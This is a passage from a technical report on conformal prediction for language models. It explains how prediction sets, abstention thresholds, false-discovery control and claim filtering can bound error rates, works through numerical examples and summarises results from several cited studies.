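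Testing each candidate separately gives the same set. A candidate's p-value is the share of the n + 1 scores (the n calibration scores and its own) that are at least as high as its own. The system keeps the candidate if its p-value is above α. In the first question, option B has a probability of 0.12, so its score is 0.88. If seven of the 99 calibration scores are 0.88 or higher, its p-value is (7 + 1)/100 = 0.08, and the system drops it.

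The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or the score is not sensible. If the scores were random numbers, each of the four options would have a 90% chance of staying in the set, and the average set would contain 3.6 of them, making the sets useless. However, the developer must choose the score before looking at the calibration answers. A developer who tries ten prompts on the calibration questions and keeps the one with the smallest sets has fitted the score to those questions, so the new question is no longer exchangeable with them.

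The choice of score also affects which questions get large sets. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, scoring each option as 1 minus its probability gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to miss the right answer too often in hard groups of questions and too rarely in easy ones. They describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, in which an option's score is its probability plus those of the more probable options. In the second question, the four options would score 0.40, 0.75, 0.95 and 1.00. This method reduces the imbalance between hard and easy groups but produces larger sets.

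### Answering only when the set has one member

A system can use a prediction set to decide when to abstain. It answers if the set has exactly one member and abstains otherwise, so it would answer the first question above and decline the second. With four options and a cut-off of 0.15, the most probable option always stays in the set, so the system answers exactly when the second most probable option falls below 0.15. The rule is therefore a form of selective answering that uses the second option's probability as the measure of doubt.

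Kumar and colleagues tested how well set size separates right answers from wrong ones. They gave LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, questions on 16 subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. For each subject they used half the questions for calibration and half for testing, with α = 0.1, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Set coverage was close to 90% in every subject. The sets were larger in subjects that were hard for the model, such as formal logic and college chemistry, than in easier ones such as marketing. The model's first choice was right much more often when the set had one member than over all questions.

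If a system answers only when its set has one member, more than 10% of its answers can be wrong even though its sets have 90% coverage. Suppose it builds sets for 1,000 questions, 100 of the sets lack the right answer, and 400 sets have one member. All 100 failures could be among those 400, and the system would then be wrong on 25% of the questions it answers.

The guarantee does limit the joint error rate. A wrong single answer is always a set that lacks the right answer, so on average at most a fraction α of all questions can get one. Dividing by coverage φ, the fraction of questions answered, gives

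selective risk ≤ α / φ.

With α = 0.1, the bound is 25% at 40% coverage, as in the example, and 100% at 10% coverage, which is no limit. A developer can lower the bound by choosing a smaller α, but this produces larger sets and so fewer single answers.

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, one-member sets contained the right answer close to 90% of the time in most subjects. This result comes from one model and one set of questions, and the proof doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. To check whether coverage is lower for some set sizes, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend grouping labelled test questions by set size and reporting the lowest coverage of any group. A guarantee for the single answers requires choosing the threshold based on the error rate of those answers.

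A model that is right on 95% of the questions already reaches 95% set coverage by returning only its first choice, so it can meet a 90% target without ever keeping a second option. The rule can even produce empty sets. If the 90th smallest calibration score were 0.30, the system would keep only options with a probability of at least 0.70, and none of the options in the second question would qualify. An empty set never contains the right answer, but the proof counts it among the permitted failures. The sensible response to an empty set is to abstain, and the developer should choose an α below the model's ordinary error rate if the sets are to offer real alternatives.

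### How set coverage varies with the calibration set

The 90% guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over calibration sets as well as new questions. A developer usually has one calibration set and keeps using the threshold q computed from it. If that set happened to contain unusually easy questions, q is too low, and the system will miss the right answer more than 10% of the time for as long as it uses q.

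If the questions are independent draws from one source and the scores have no ties, the long-run set coverage over possible calibration sets follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates give it as

Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, set coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, so a value of 87% or 93% would be unremarkable. With n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.95 points, and set coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration questions enough for most purposes. The standard deviation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it from 0.95 points would take about 4,000 calibration questions. Some of the MMLU subjects provided only about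 50, which gives a standard deviation of about 4 points and explains why Kumar and colleagues averaged over so many splits.

A developer who wants more than good average coverage can ask for a high-probability guarantee, which holds for all but a small fraction of calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that the same procedure provides this guarantee if the developer uses a slightly higher score as the threshold. To get set coverage of at least 90% for all but 5% of calibration sets, a developer with 99 questions would use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. With 1,000 questions, the threshold would move from the 901st smallest score to about the 916th. Average set coverage must therefore be 95% with the smaller calibration set, but only about 91.5% with the larger one. This stronger guarantee requires independent draws, not just exchangeability.

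### Building sets from free text

Step 3 of the procedure scores every candidate answer. That is easy with four options but impossible with every possible piece of text. Open-ended questions also often have many acceptable answers, so a set needs to contain only one of them.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling from the model. The system starts with an empty set and repeats three steps:

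1. It samples a new answer from the model.
2. It rejects the answer if its estimated quality is below one threshold, or if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above another. Otherwise it adds the answer to the set.
3. It estimates how likely the set is to contain an acceptable answer. If this estimate reaches a third threshold, it stops and returns the set.

The system also stops after a fixed number of samples, 20 in their experiments.

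A simplified case shows why a stopping rule can work. If each sample had an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, the probability that the first k samples were all unacceptable would be 0.7 to the power k. This is 11.8% for six samples and 8.2% for seven, so seven samples would be enough for 90% set coverage. In practice, the chance is unknown and differs from question to question, and samples may contain the same mistakes, so the thresholds have to come from calibration data.

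Quach and colleagues choose all three thresholds together, using the Learn Then Test procedure. They run each combination of thresholds on calibration questions and count how often the set contains no acceptable answer. They then calculate the probability of seeing so few failures if the combination's true failure rate were at the allowed limit. With 99 questions and a limit of 10%, the probability is 2.5% for four or fewer failures and 6.1% for five or fewer. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad combination, a combination can have at most four failures to be approved. The same calculation is why the 95th smallest score replaces the 90th.

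Testing more combinations makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. To prevent this, Quach and colleagues use part of the calibration data to pick and rank promising combinations. They then test these in order on the remaining data and stop at the first one that fails. Among those that pass, they choose the one that best balances set size against the number of unnecessary samples. This gives a high-probability guarantee that, for at least 95% of calibration sets, the system's answer sets contain an acceptable answer at the target rate or better. If no combination passes, the procedure gives a null result, and the developer has to relax the target or abandon the task.

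They tested the method on three tasks, each with its own definition of an acceptable answer.

| Task | Model | An answer counts as acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on chest X-rays | A small image-to-text model trained for the task | An automatic labeller gives it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report |
| Summaries of news articles | T5-XL, trained for the task | Its word overlap with a human summary reaches a set level |
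| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B | It matches a reference answer exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation |

Over 100 trials on each task, the average failure rate often came close to the target but never exceeded it. Quach and colleagues also compared rules for deciding when to stop sampling. The simplest rule only counts the samples. Two others use either the highest or the sum of the model's probabilities for the answers in the set. On trivia questions, both produced sets less than half as large on average as counting did. On the two tasks with longer texts, counting gave sets of similar size, but the highest-probability rule generally drew fewer samples after an acceptable answer had appeared.

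These results are consistent with the theory, but the guarantee holds only for the definition of "acceptable" used in calibration. For example, a news summary can share many words with a human one and still get a name or a number wrong. The user also gets several X-ray reports without knowing which is acceptable. Quach and colleagues partly address this with a second procedure that picks out individual sentences likely to be correct.

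### When no sample is right

A set made from samples can contain a right answer only if the model produces one. If all 20 samples are wrong for 15% of questions, no method of choosing among them can raise set coverage above 85%. Quach and colleagues' procedure returns a null result when the target is impossible, and they compare methods only at achievable targets.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* that many other methods assume every question has at least one right answer among its samples. This assumption can make a guarantee look much stronger than it is. Suppose 15% of questions have no right answer among their samples, and a developer drops these from the calibration set. If set coverage is then 90% on questions like those that remain, it is only 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, over all the questions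 users send.

Li and colleagues keep the failed questions in the calibration set and use them to estimate the lowest error level that sampling allows. If m of the n calibration questions have no acceptable sample, they put this floor at

m / (n + 1).

They then give each sample a reliability score and look for the strictest cut-off at which

(f + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where f is the number of calibration questions whose set has no acceptable answer after the cut-off. The added 1 treats the new question as a failure, since nobody knows how it will turn out.

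Suppose 12 of 99 calibration questions have no acceptable sample. The floor is 12/100, or 12%, so a target of 10% is impossible. A target of 20% allows f to reach 19, so the cut-off can remove the right answers to seven more questions in exchange for smaller sets. Li and colleagues state that the guarantee holds for any target at or above the floor, but their rule requires a slightly higher target. Even if the system keeps every sample, the left-hand side is 13/100, so 13% is the lowest target with a valid cut-off. The gap is 1/(n + 1), which is negligible with thousands of calibration questions.

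A larger difficulty is that the floor is an estimate. If the model fails to produce a right answer for 15% of all questions, a calibration set of 99 could easily contain only 12 such questions. The rule would then accept a target of 13%, although no selection from the samples could meet it on new questions. Unlike Quach and colleagues' method, Li and colleagues' marginal guarantee does not protect against unlucky calibration sets, so a cautious developer should choose a target well above the floor.

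The experiments used 4,000 questions from each of six collections, including medical and financial ones, and five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model sampled 20 answers per question. Across 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves, set coverage usually missed targets below the floor, but stayed close to or exceeded the required level for targets above it. The 20 samples generally included an acceptable answer more often than the model's single most likely answer was acceptable, which is the main reason to return a set.

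Drawing more samples lowered the floor, but each addition helped less than the one before. Changing the parts of the reliability score barely affected coverage but clearly affected set size, as the theory predicts. On TriviaQA, calibrating on 10% of the questions instead of 50% made little difference, although 10% was still 400 questions.

Li and colleagues counted an answer as acceptable if a language model rated it similar enough in meaning to the reference answer. When they repeated the tests with two looser similarity cut-offs, the pattern stayed the same, but the floor changed. But a similarity rating is a weak test of a medical answer, because two sentences that differ only in the dose can look almost identical. A developer would need a stricter check before relying on the resulting figure.

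Prediction sets also do little to reveal an error that the model makes every time. If all 20 samples repeat the same misconception, removing duplicates leaves a set whose only member is wrong. The rule of answering only when the set has one member would let that answer through, as would a filter based on semantic entropy.

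## Setting a threshold that bounds errors among accepted answers

Most question-answering systems return one answer or none, so their users want to know how often the answers they receive are wrong. The developer's task is to find the highest coverage at which selective risk stays below a limit, which Franc and colleagues call the bounded-improvement model. A developer who works from a sample of labelled questions has to allow for sampling error, and different ways of doing so give different guarantees.

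### What a guarantee can cover

Some methods limit the joint error rate, which is the share of all questions that the system answers incorrectly. Others limit selective risk, which is the joint error rate divided by coverage. If the joint error rate is 5% and coverage is 40%, 12.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. A system that always abstains meets any limit on the joint error rate because it gives no wrong answers.

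As with prediction sets, a guarantee can be marginal, meaning it holds on average over calibration sets, or high-probability, meaning it holds for all but a small fraction of them.

If a system handles questions in batches, such as a day's X-ray reports, a developer can also limit the false discovery rate (FDR). This is the fraction of released answers that are wrong, averaged over batches. A batch with no released answers counts as zero.

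| Guarantee | Meaning with a limit of 5% |
|---|---|
| Marginal, on the joint error rate | On average over calibration sets, at most 5% of all questions get a wrong answer |
| High-probability, on the joint error rate | For at least 95% of calibration sets, at most 5% of all questions get a wrong answer |
| High-probability, on selective risk | For at least 95% of calibration sets, at most 5% of the answers given are wrong |
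| False discovery rate | On average over calibration sets and batches, at most 5% of the answers released from a batch are wrong |

Papers name these guarantees inconsistently, so the formula a paper proves is a more reliable guide to its guarantee than the name. Several papers use "false discovery rate" for what this report calls selective risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses "conformal risk control" for a method with a high-probability guarantee on selective risk, although the original method of that name has a marginal guarantee.

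### Certifying one threshold

Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that the selective risk is at most 5%, and has the 1,000 labelled questions in five confidence bands. At 60% coverage the observed risk is exactly 5%, which leaves no margin for sampling error.

For a threshold fixed in advance and independent questions, the number of errors among n accepted answers follows a binomial distribution. If the developer sees k errors, the upper bound b on the true risk is the solution of

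Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k.

b is the risk at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be 5%. It is called the Clopper–Pearson bound, and for a single threshold it is above the true risk for at least 95% of calibration sets.

| Coverage | Errors / answers | Observed risk | Upper bound | Chance of so few errors if the true risk were 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
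| 20% | 2 / 200 | 1% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 10 / 400 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 30 / 600 | 5% | 6.7% | 55% |

The last column gives the p-value for each threshold. The developer can certify a threshold if its p-value is at most 5%, which is the same as requiring an upper bound of at most 5%. The thresholds with 20% and 40% coverage pass, and the one with 60% coverage fails. To pass at 60%, the system could have made only about 20 errors, but it made 30.

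A simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln 20 / 2n) to the observed risk. This adds 8.7 percentage points for 200 answers and 6.1 points for 400, so it would certify none of these thresholds. The formula does not account for error counts varying less when errors are rare, as they are in a good selective system.

### Testing several thresholds

The 95% confidence applies to one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tests many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes is more likely to end up with one whose true risk exceeds the limit. If 20 thresholds all had a true risk just above the limit and their tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Tests of neighbouring thresholds share most of their answers, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

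Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm for image classifiers addresses this. It sorts the m labelled examples by confidence and runs a binary search over how many to accept. It computes the exact binomial bound with half the examples accepted, then accepts more if the bound is below the limit and fewer otherwise. The search takes log₂ m steps, rounded up, and the algorithm divides the allowed probability of failure equally among them. With 1,000 questions there are ten steps, so each bound needs 99.5% confidence. At that level the bound for 10 errors in 400 answers rises to about 5.3%, and the developer could certify 20% coverage but not 40%.

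They used about 5,000 labelled images to set thresholds with 99.9% confidence. For photographs in ten classes and an error limit of 1%, the network answered 79% of the test images and mislabelled 0.92% of those. With 100 classes and a limit of 2%, it answered 21%, with an error rate of 1.87%. The error rate on answered test images was below the computed bound in every case they report.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that the binary search may fail to find a threshold that meets the limit, because selective risk can rise as well as fall when the threshold becomes stricter. The proof also treats each tested threshold as fixed, although the search picks it using earlier results on the same labels.

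*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced a procedure that removes both difficulties, and Quach and colleagues use it to build sets of answers. The developer computes a p-value for each threshold on a list fixed in advance. The guarantee holds for all the thresholds that pass at once, so the developer can choose any of them, such as the one with the highest coverage, without weakening it.

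The simplest way to allow for several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds, each p-value must be at most 1%, and the threshold with 40% coverage just passes, with a p-value of 0.94%. With 100 thresholds, the limit is 0.05%, and neither 20% nor 40% coverage passes. Testing more thresholds can therefore leave the developer with none that passes.

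Fixed-order testing avoids this problem. Before looking at the calibration results, the developer decides the order in which to test the thresholds, usually from strictest to loosest. The developer then tests each threshold at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. In the example, 20% and 40% coverage pass and 60% fails, so the developer never tests 80% or 100%. The certified system answers 40% of the questions.

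No correction for multiple testing is needed because the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if it passes the first one in the order whose true risk is above the limit. This has at most a 5% chance of happening. All the thresholds before that one are within the limit, and the procedure can't reach those after it without passing it. The argument works for any order, but a poor order may make the procedure stop early.

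The starting point matters for the same reason. If the strictest threshold accepts only 50 answers and all of them are right, the upper bound on the error rate is still 5.8%, so the first test fails and the developer certifies nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues ignored thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 answers when they applied the method to ImageNet with a limit of 15%. They also describe starting from several points in the order and dividing the 5% among them, so that one failed test doesn't end the procedure. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses fixed-order testing to lengthen lists of recommendations until the false discovery rate can no longer be certified.

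### Results with language models

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) applied binomial bounds to seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each answer by semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, and randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows TriviaQA results for five of the models, using the Clopper–Pearson bound. Coverage is averaged over the splits in which the method found a threshold.

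| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Coverage, 5% limit | Splits with no threshold, 5% limit | Coverage, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 | 100% |

Qwen2.5-14B makes fewer errors than Llama when both answer every question, but has lower coverage at the 5% error limit. Coverage under a strict limit depends on how well the score separates the remaining errors from correct answers, and semantic entropy evidently does this better for Llama. With Hoeffding's inequality and a 5% limit, six of the seven models had no valid threshold in any of the 100 splits.

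The published algorithm does not quite match the theorem. The theorem requires a list of K thresholds fixed in advance and divides the allowed probability of failure by K. The algorithm instead tries every calibration score as a threshold, uses the undivided probability and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-order testing, but that needs no correction because it stops at the first threshold that fails, and their algorithm continues. Stopping there would fix the problem.

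The results also show a limitation of every high-probability guarantee of this type: finding no threshold counts as a success. If every threshold has a true risk slightly above the limit, up to 5% of calibration sets may still produce one, and its risk will always be too high. Vicuna-7B had a threshold in only one split at the 5% limit, with a test error rate of 5.7%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Vicuna-13B had a threshold in 14 splits, with an average error rate of 5.5%. These thresholds accepted only about 4% of the questions, so the measured error rates are noisy, and the missing correction may have contributed to the excess errors. A developer who gets a threshold after several failed attempts on new calibration sets has good reason to distrust it.

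### Conformal risk control

Limiting the joint error rate is easier, since it can only fall as the threshold becomes stricter. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to any bounded loss with this property. For abstention, the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The developer picks the loosest threshold for which

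(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where w is the number of wrong answers given on n calibration questions. Li and colleagues use the same rule for prediction sets.

With 1,000 questions and α = 5%, the rule allows 49 wrong answers. The top three bands contain 30 wrong answers, and a quarter of the answers in the fourth band are wrong, so the system can accept about 76 answers from the fourth band. It then answers about 68% of the questions, with a joint error rate of 4.9% and a selective risk of 7.2%.

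The proof compares the chosen threshold with one that the developer could choose if the new question's label were also known:

1. With all n + 1 labels, the developer would pick the loosest threshold at which the average loss is at most α. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also at most α.
2. The actual rule adds 1 to w, which treats the new question as a wrong answer. Its threshold is therefore at least as strict as the one in step 1.
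3. A stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the bound still holds.

For selective risk, the proof fails at step 3. Suppose each wrong answer has a loss of 1 − α, each right answer a loss of −α and each abstention a loss of 0. The average loss is then zero or less exactly when selective risk is at most α. But if the system becomes stricter and declines a question it would have answered correctly, the loss on that question rises from −α to 0, so the loss is not monotone.

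Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some non-monotone losses the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They suggest replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but for selective risk it gives right answers a loss of 0 at every threshold, so nothing offsets the wrong ones. Once the allowance for the new question is added, the average loss is always above zero, so no threshold can pass. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with one that smooths only the average loss. The second method inflates the risk estimate less, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite calibration data.

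*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a monotone loss makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning that leaving one example out of the data doesn't raise the expected loss on that example above the limit. The second shows that stability gives the bound. A method without a monotone loss can therefore still have a guarantee if someone can prove that it is stable enough.

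Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss close to the chosen limit, α. For independent examples and losses without sudden jumps shared by many examples, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), which is within 0.2 percentage points of the limit when n = 1,000. One test involved outlining growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the fraction of the growth missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the average fraction missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average stayed within the limit, as guaranteed, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

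### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used conformal risk control to decide when a language model should abstain. They generated one answer from Google's Gemini Pro without randomness and ten more with randomness. They then used the model to assess how many of the ten matched the first answer, given the question. The system released the first answer if the number of matches reached a threshold. The guarantee is marginal and applies to the joint error rate. They sought the threshold that satisfied this guarantee with the fewest abstentions.

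They compared this score with the probability of the answer's tokens on two sets of questions. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores performed about equally well. On Temporal Sequences, which includes many long responses, counting matches led to significantly fewer abstentions at the same error limit. The conformal method kept the error rate within its limit on both sets. Simply choosing the loosest threshold whose observed joint error rate was below the limit could let the error rate exceed it when the calibration set was small.

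A marginal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so it only weakly limits the error rate for any single set. Without further assumptions, a marginal limit of 5% gives 95% confidence only that the joint error rate is below 100%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also tested high-probability versions, which require a larger margin. In the 1,000-question example, an exact binomial bound with 95% confidence allows 38 wrong answers instead of 49, and coverage falls from about 68% to 63%. Here, testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, always finds the loosest one that passes.

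### Selecting answers from a batch

Conformal alignment controls the false discovery rate in a batch. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, first divide the labelled questions in two. One part trains a small model to predict whether an answer is right, using scores such as P(True) and semantic entropy. The other part, with n questions, is the calibration set. Each answer in a batch of m new questions gets the p-value

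p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers with an equal or higher predicted score) / (n + 1).

The system then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most α × k/m, and releases the k corresponding answers. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control false discoveries.

Suppose the 1,000 questions are the calibration set and a batch of 100 new questions has 20 in each confidence band. At most 10 wrong calibration answers score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer in the second band, so its p-value is at most 11/1,001, or 1.1%. The limit for k = 40 is 5% × 40/100 = 2%, so the 40 answers in the top two bands pass. For k = 60, the p-value could be as high as 31/1,001, or 3.1%, just over the limit of 3%. The system releases slightly fewer than 60 answers.

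The rule is easier to understand as an estimate of selective risk. The p-value approximates the joint error rate at a given threshold, and k/m is the fraction of the batch released. Dividing the p-value by k/m gives 3.1/60, or 5.2%, when 60 answers are released. The method releases more than the 40% certified by fixed-order testing because it only has to meet the limit on average.

For a batch of one question, the rule becomes the one used in conformal risk control, and the false discovery rate equals the joint error rate. In larger batches, whether an answer is accepted also depends on the other questions. The same doubtful answer may pass in a batch of mostly easy questions and fail in a harder one, because each additional easy answer raises k, which raises the limit.

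Gui and colleagues tested the method on batches of 500 TriviaQA questions and averaged the results over 500 runs. The false discovery rate stayed within every limit they tried. With a 5% limit, the system released about half of the right answers from Llama 2 13B, but almost none from OPT-13B, an older model that was wrong on about half of the questions. A simple alternative, releasing any answer with a P(True) of at least 95%, exceeded the limit because the model was overconfident, and it also released fewer right answers.

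The method was also used to select computer-written reports on chest X-rays. A report counted as correct if an automatic labeller gave it the same result as the radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. The method again stayed within its error limits, but it accepted a smaller share of the correct reports than of the correct answers in the question-answering tests. About 500 labelled examples, including those used to train the predictor, were enough for good results, and 2,000 improved them only slightly.

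### How many labels a certificate needs

The lowest error rate α that a developer can certify as a limit for accepted answers depends on n, the number of accepted calibration answers. If all n are correct, certifying α with 95% confidence requires (1 − α)^n ≤ 0.05. The last column assumes 40% coverage.

| Limit on selective risk | Accepted answers needed with no errors | Labelled questions needed |
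|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About 150 |
| 1% | 299 | About 750 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 7,500 |

With the exact bound, certifying an error limit of α takes roughly 3/α accepted answers, even if all of them are correct. For a 5% limit, that is about 60 answers, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would need 600. Salem and colleagues set thresholds for separate groups of questions with a limit of 10%. They exclude any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples because the limit could not be certified for a group that small even if every answer were correct.

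These numbers are minimums. A system with a true selective risk of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error. If there is one error, the developer needs 473 answers to certify the 1% limit, and if there are two, 628. The top band in the example has 2 errors in 200 answers, an observed risk of 1%, but the lowest limit the developer can certify for it is 3.1%.

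Raising the confidence level requires far fewer additional answers than lowering the error limit. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence at a 5% limit raises the minimum from 59 to 135 answers, while reducing the limit from 5% to 0.1% at 95% confidence raises it to 2,995. The calculation uses only accepted answers, so a developer who has fixed a threshold in advance can compute confidence scores for many questions and label only the answers that score above it.

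### Errors in the labels

All these bounds assume that the labels are correct. For free text, though, the labels often come from a program or another language model that checks whether an answer matches the reference, and errors in that check directly affect the bound.

Suppose the grader marks a third of the wrong answers as correct. The 10 errors counted at 40% coverage are really 15, and the upper bound rises from 4.2% to about 5.7%. The developer believes the system is certified at 5%, but with correct labels it would pass only at 20% coverage, where 3 errors in 200 answers give a bound of about 3.8%. More calibration questions would not help, because the grader would miss a third of the errors in those too. If the grader instead marks right answers as wrong, the bound still holds, but the system abstains more than it needs to.

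*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) bounds the error rate among the answers given, counting an answer as right if the reference answer follows logically from it. For example, "He died on 5 May 1821" matches the reference "1821". The paper proposes one algorithm that uses human labels for this relation and another that also learns from unlabelled examples. This definition of a right answer handles differences in wording well, but it can count an answer as right even when it includes a false detail. "He died in Paris in 1821" also implies "1821", even if he died somewhere else.

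A later paper on computer code, *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025), puts a separate limit on the grader's mistakes. It proves that

true selective risk ≤ selective risk according to the grader + ε,

where ε limits the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong but that the grader marks as right. If ε is 1%, a developer who wants a total of 5% must certify 4% according to the grader. In the example, the bound of 4.2% at 40% coverage is then too high, and only 20% coverage passes.

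Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues counted grading errors by checking 100 answers by hand for each set of questions. On TriviaQA, an answer was graded as right if it contained at least half of the words in the reference, and this rule produced no errors. On Temporal Sequences, where answers are longer, the same rule produced 13 errors, and grading by F1, a common measure of word overlap, produced 45. Asking the language model to rate the similarity of the answer and the reference from 1 to 10, and accepting ratings of 7 or more, reduced the errors to 4.

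They also apply conformal risk control to the grader. A stricter similarity cut-off never increases the number of wrong answers marked as right, so this loss is monotone. The allowance is (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 5 percentage points, on Temporal Sequences and 1 point on TriviaQA. An allowance of 5 points uses up a 5% limit, leaving no room for wrong answers that the grader recognises. With a limit that strict, the developer would have to check more answers by hand to reduce the allowance, or have people grade the accepted calibration answers directly, which means reading 400 answers in the example.

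## Long answers: removing claims until the rest can be guaranteed

A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, and a single false one makes the whole text incorrect. If each of ten claims has an independent 97% chance of being true, all ten are true only 0.97^10, or 74%, of the time. With 30 claims, this falls to 40%. For all ten claims to be true 90% of the time, each would need about a 99% chance of being true. In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a model that knows little about a person gets several details wrong at once. For the same average number of false claims, clustering puts them in fewer answers, so somewhat more answers are entirely true.

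A system that can only release or withhold whole answers may have to discard nine true claims because a tenth is doubtful. It loses less if it can remove the doubtful claim and release the rest.

### Conformal factuality

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adds a statistical guarantee, called conformal factuality, to this kind of filtering. It counts an answer as correct if the answer follows from a reference, which can be one document, an encyclopedia or everything a search engine can find. If the reference gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace as Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, then "Kentucky" is correct and "Idaho" is not. Removing details can turn an incorrect answer into a correct one, and an answer that asserts nothing is always correct.

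This definition lets a single text work like a prediction set, so the user doesn't have to read a list of candidates. "Kentucky" represents the set of more specific answers that imply it, such as each town or farm in the state. That set contains the true birthplace exactly when "Kentucky" is correct, so a method that guarantees set coverage also guarantees correctness.

The procedure has five steps:

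1. The model answers n calibration questions, and a program splits each answer into claims.
2. The developer computes a confidence score for each claim and labels it true or false according to the reference.
3. For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold above which every remaining claim is true. This is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim.
4. The developer sorts these n thresholds and takes the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, as for prediction sets.
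5. For a new question, the system removes every claim that does not score above this threshold and merges the others into a text.

Suppose nine calibration answers have the thresholds 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth threshold is 0.63. If a new answer has four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, the system keeps only the first two. With α = 0.1, it would use the ninth threshold, 0.90, and keep only the first claim. With α = 0.05, k rounds up to 10, but there are only nine thresholds, so the system would have to remove every claim.

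The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows which one it is. If that claim scores 0.63 or less, the filtered answer is entirely true. The chance of this is at least 8/10 if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, by the same counting argument used for prediction sets. As with prediction sets, the guarantee is marginal and holds even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score tends to raise the threshold and remove more true claims.

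### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They took 50 inputs from each of three collections: requests for biographies, questions that people had typed into Google (Natural Questions) and competition mathematics problems (MATH). They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. The scoring method that worked best was to generate five more answers to the same input and count how many supported the claim.

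| Collection | Answers entirely true before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | About 25% | About 80% | About half |
| Natural Questions | About 75% | About 15 points higher | About a quarter |
| MATH | About 75% | About 15 points higher | About a tenth |

Most biographies lost about half their claims, so the filter did not reach 80% just by removing every claim from the difficult ones. In an entry on the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date and place of birth and some award nominations but kept the claims about his newspaper, books and teaching. It removed every claim from an entry on the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the user got only a suggestion to try a search engine.

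Mohri and Hashimoto split each collection in half 1,000 times, calibrating the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. On average, the share of entirely true answers was very close to the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Each half contained only 25 answers.

They also tried requiring only a certain fraction of the remaining claims to be true, such as 70% for biographies. The system then removed fewer claims, but they found the gain small.

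### What the guarantee rests on

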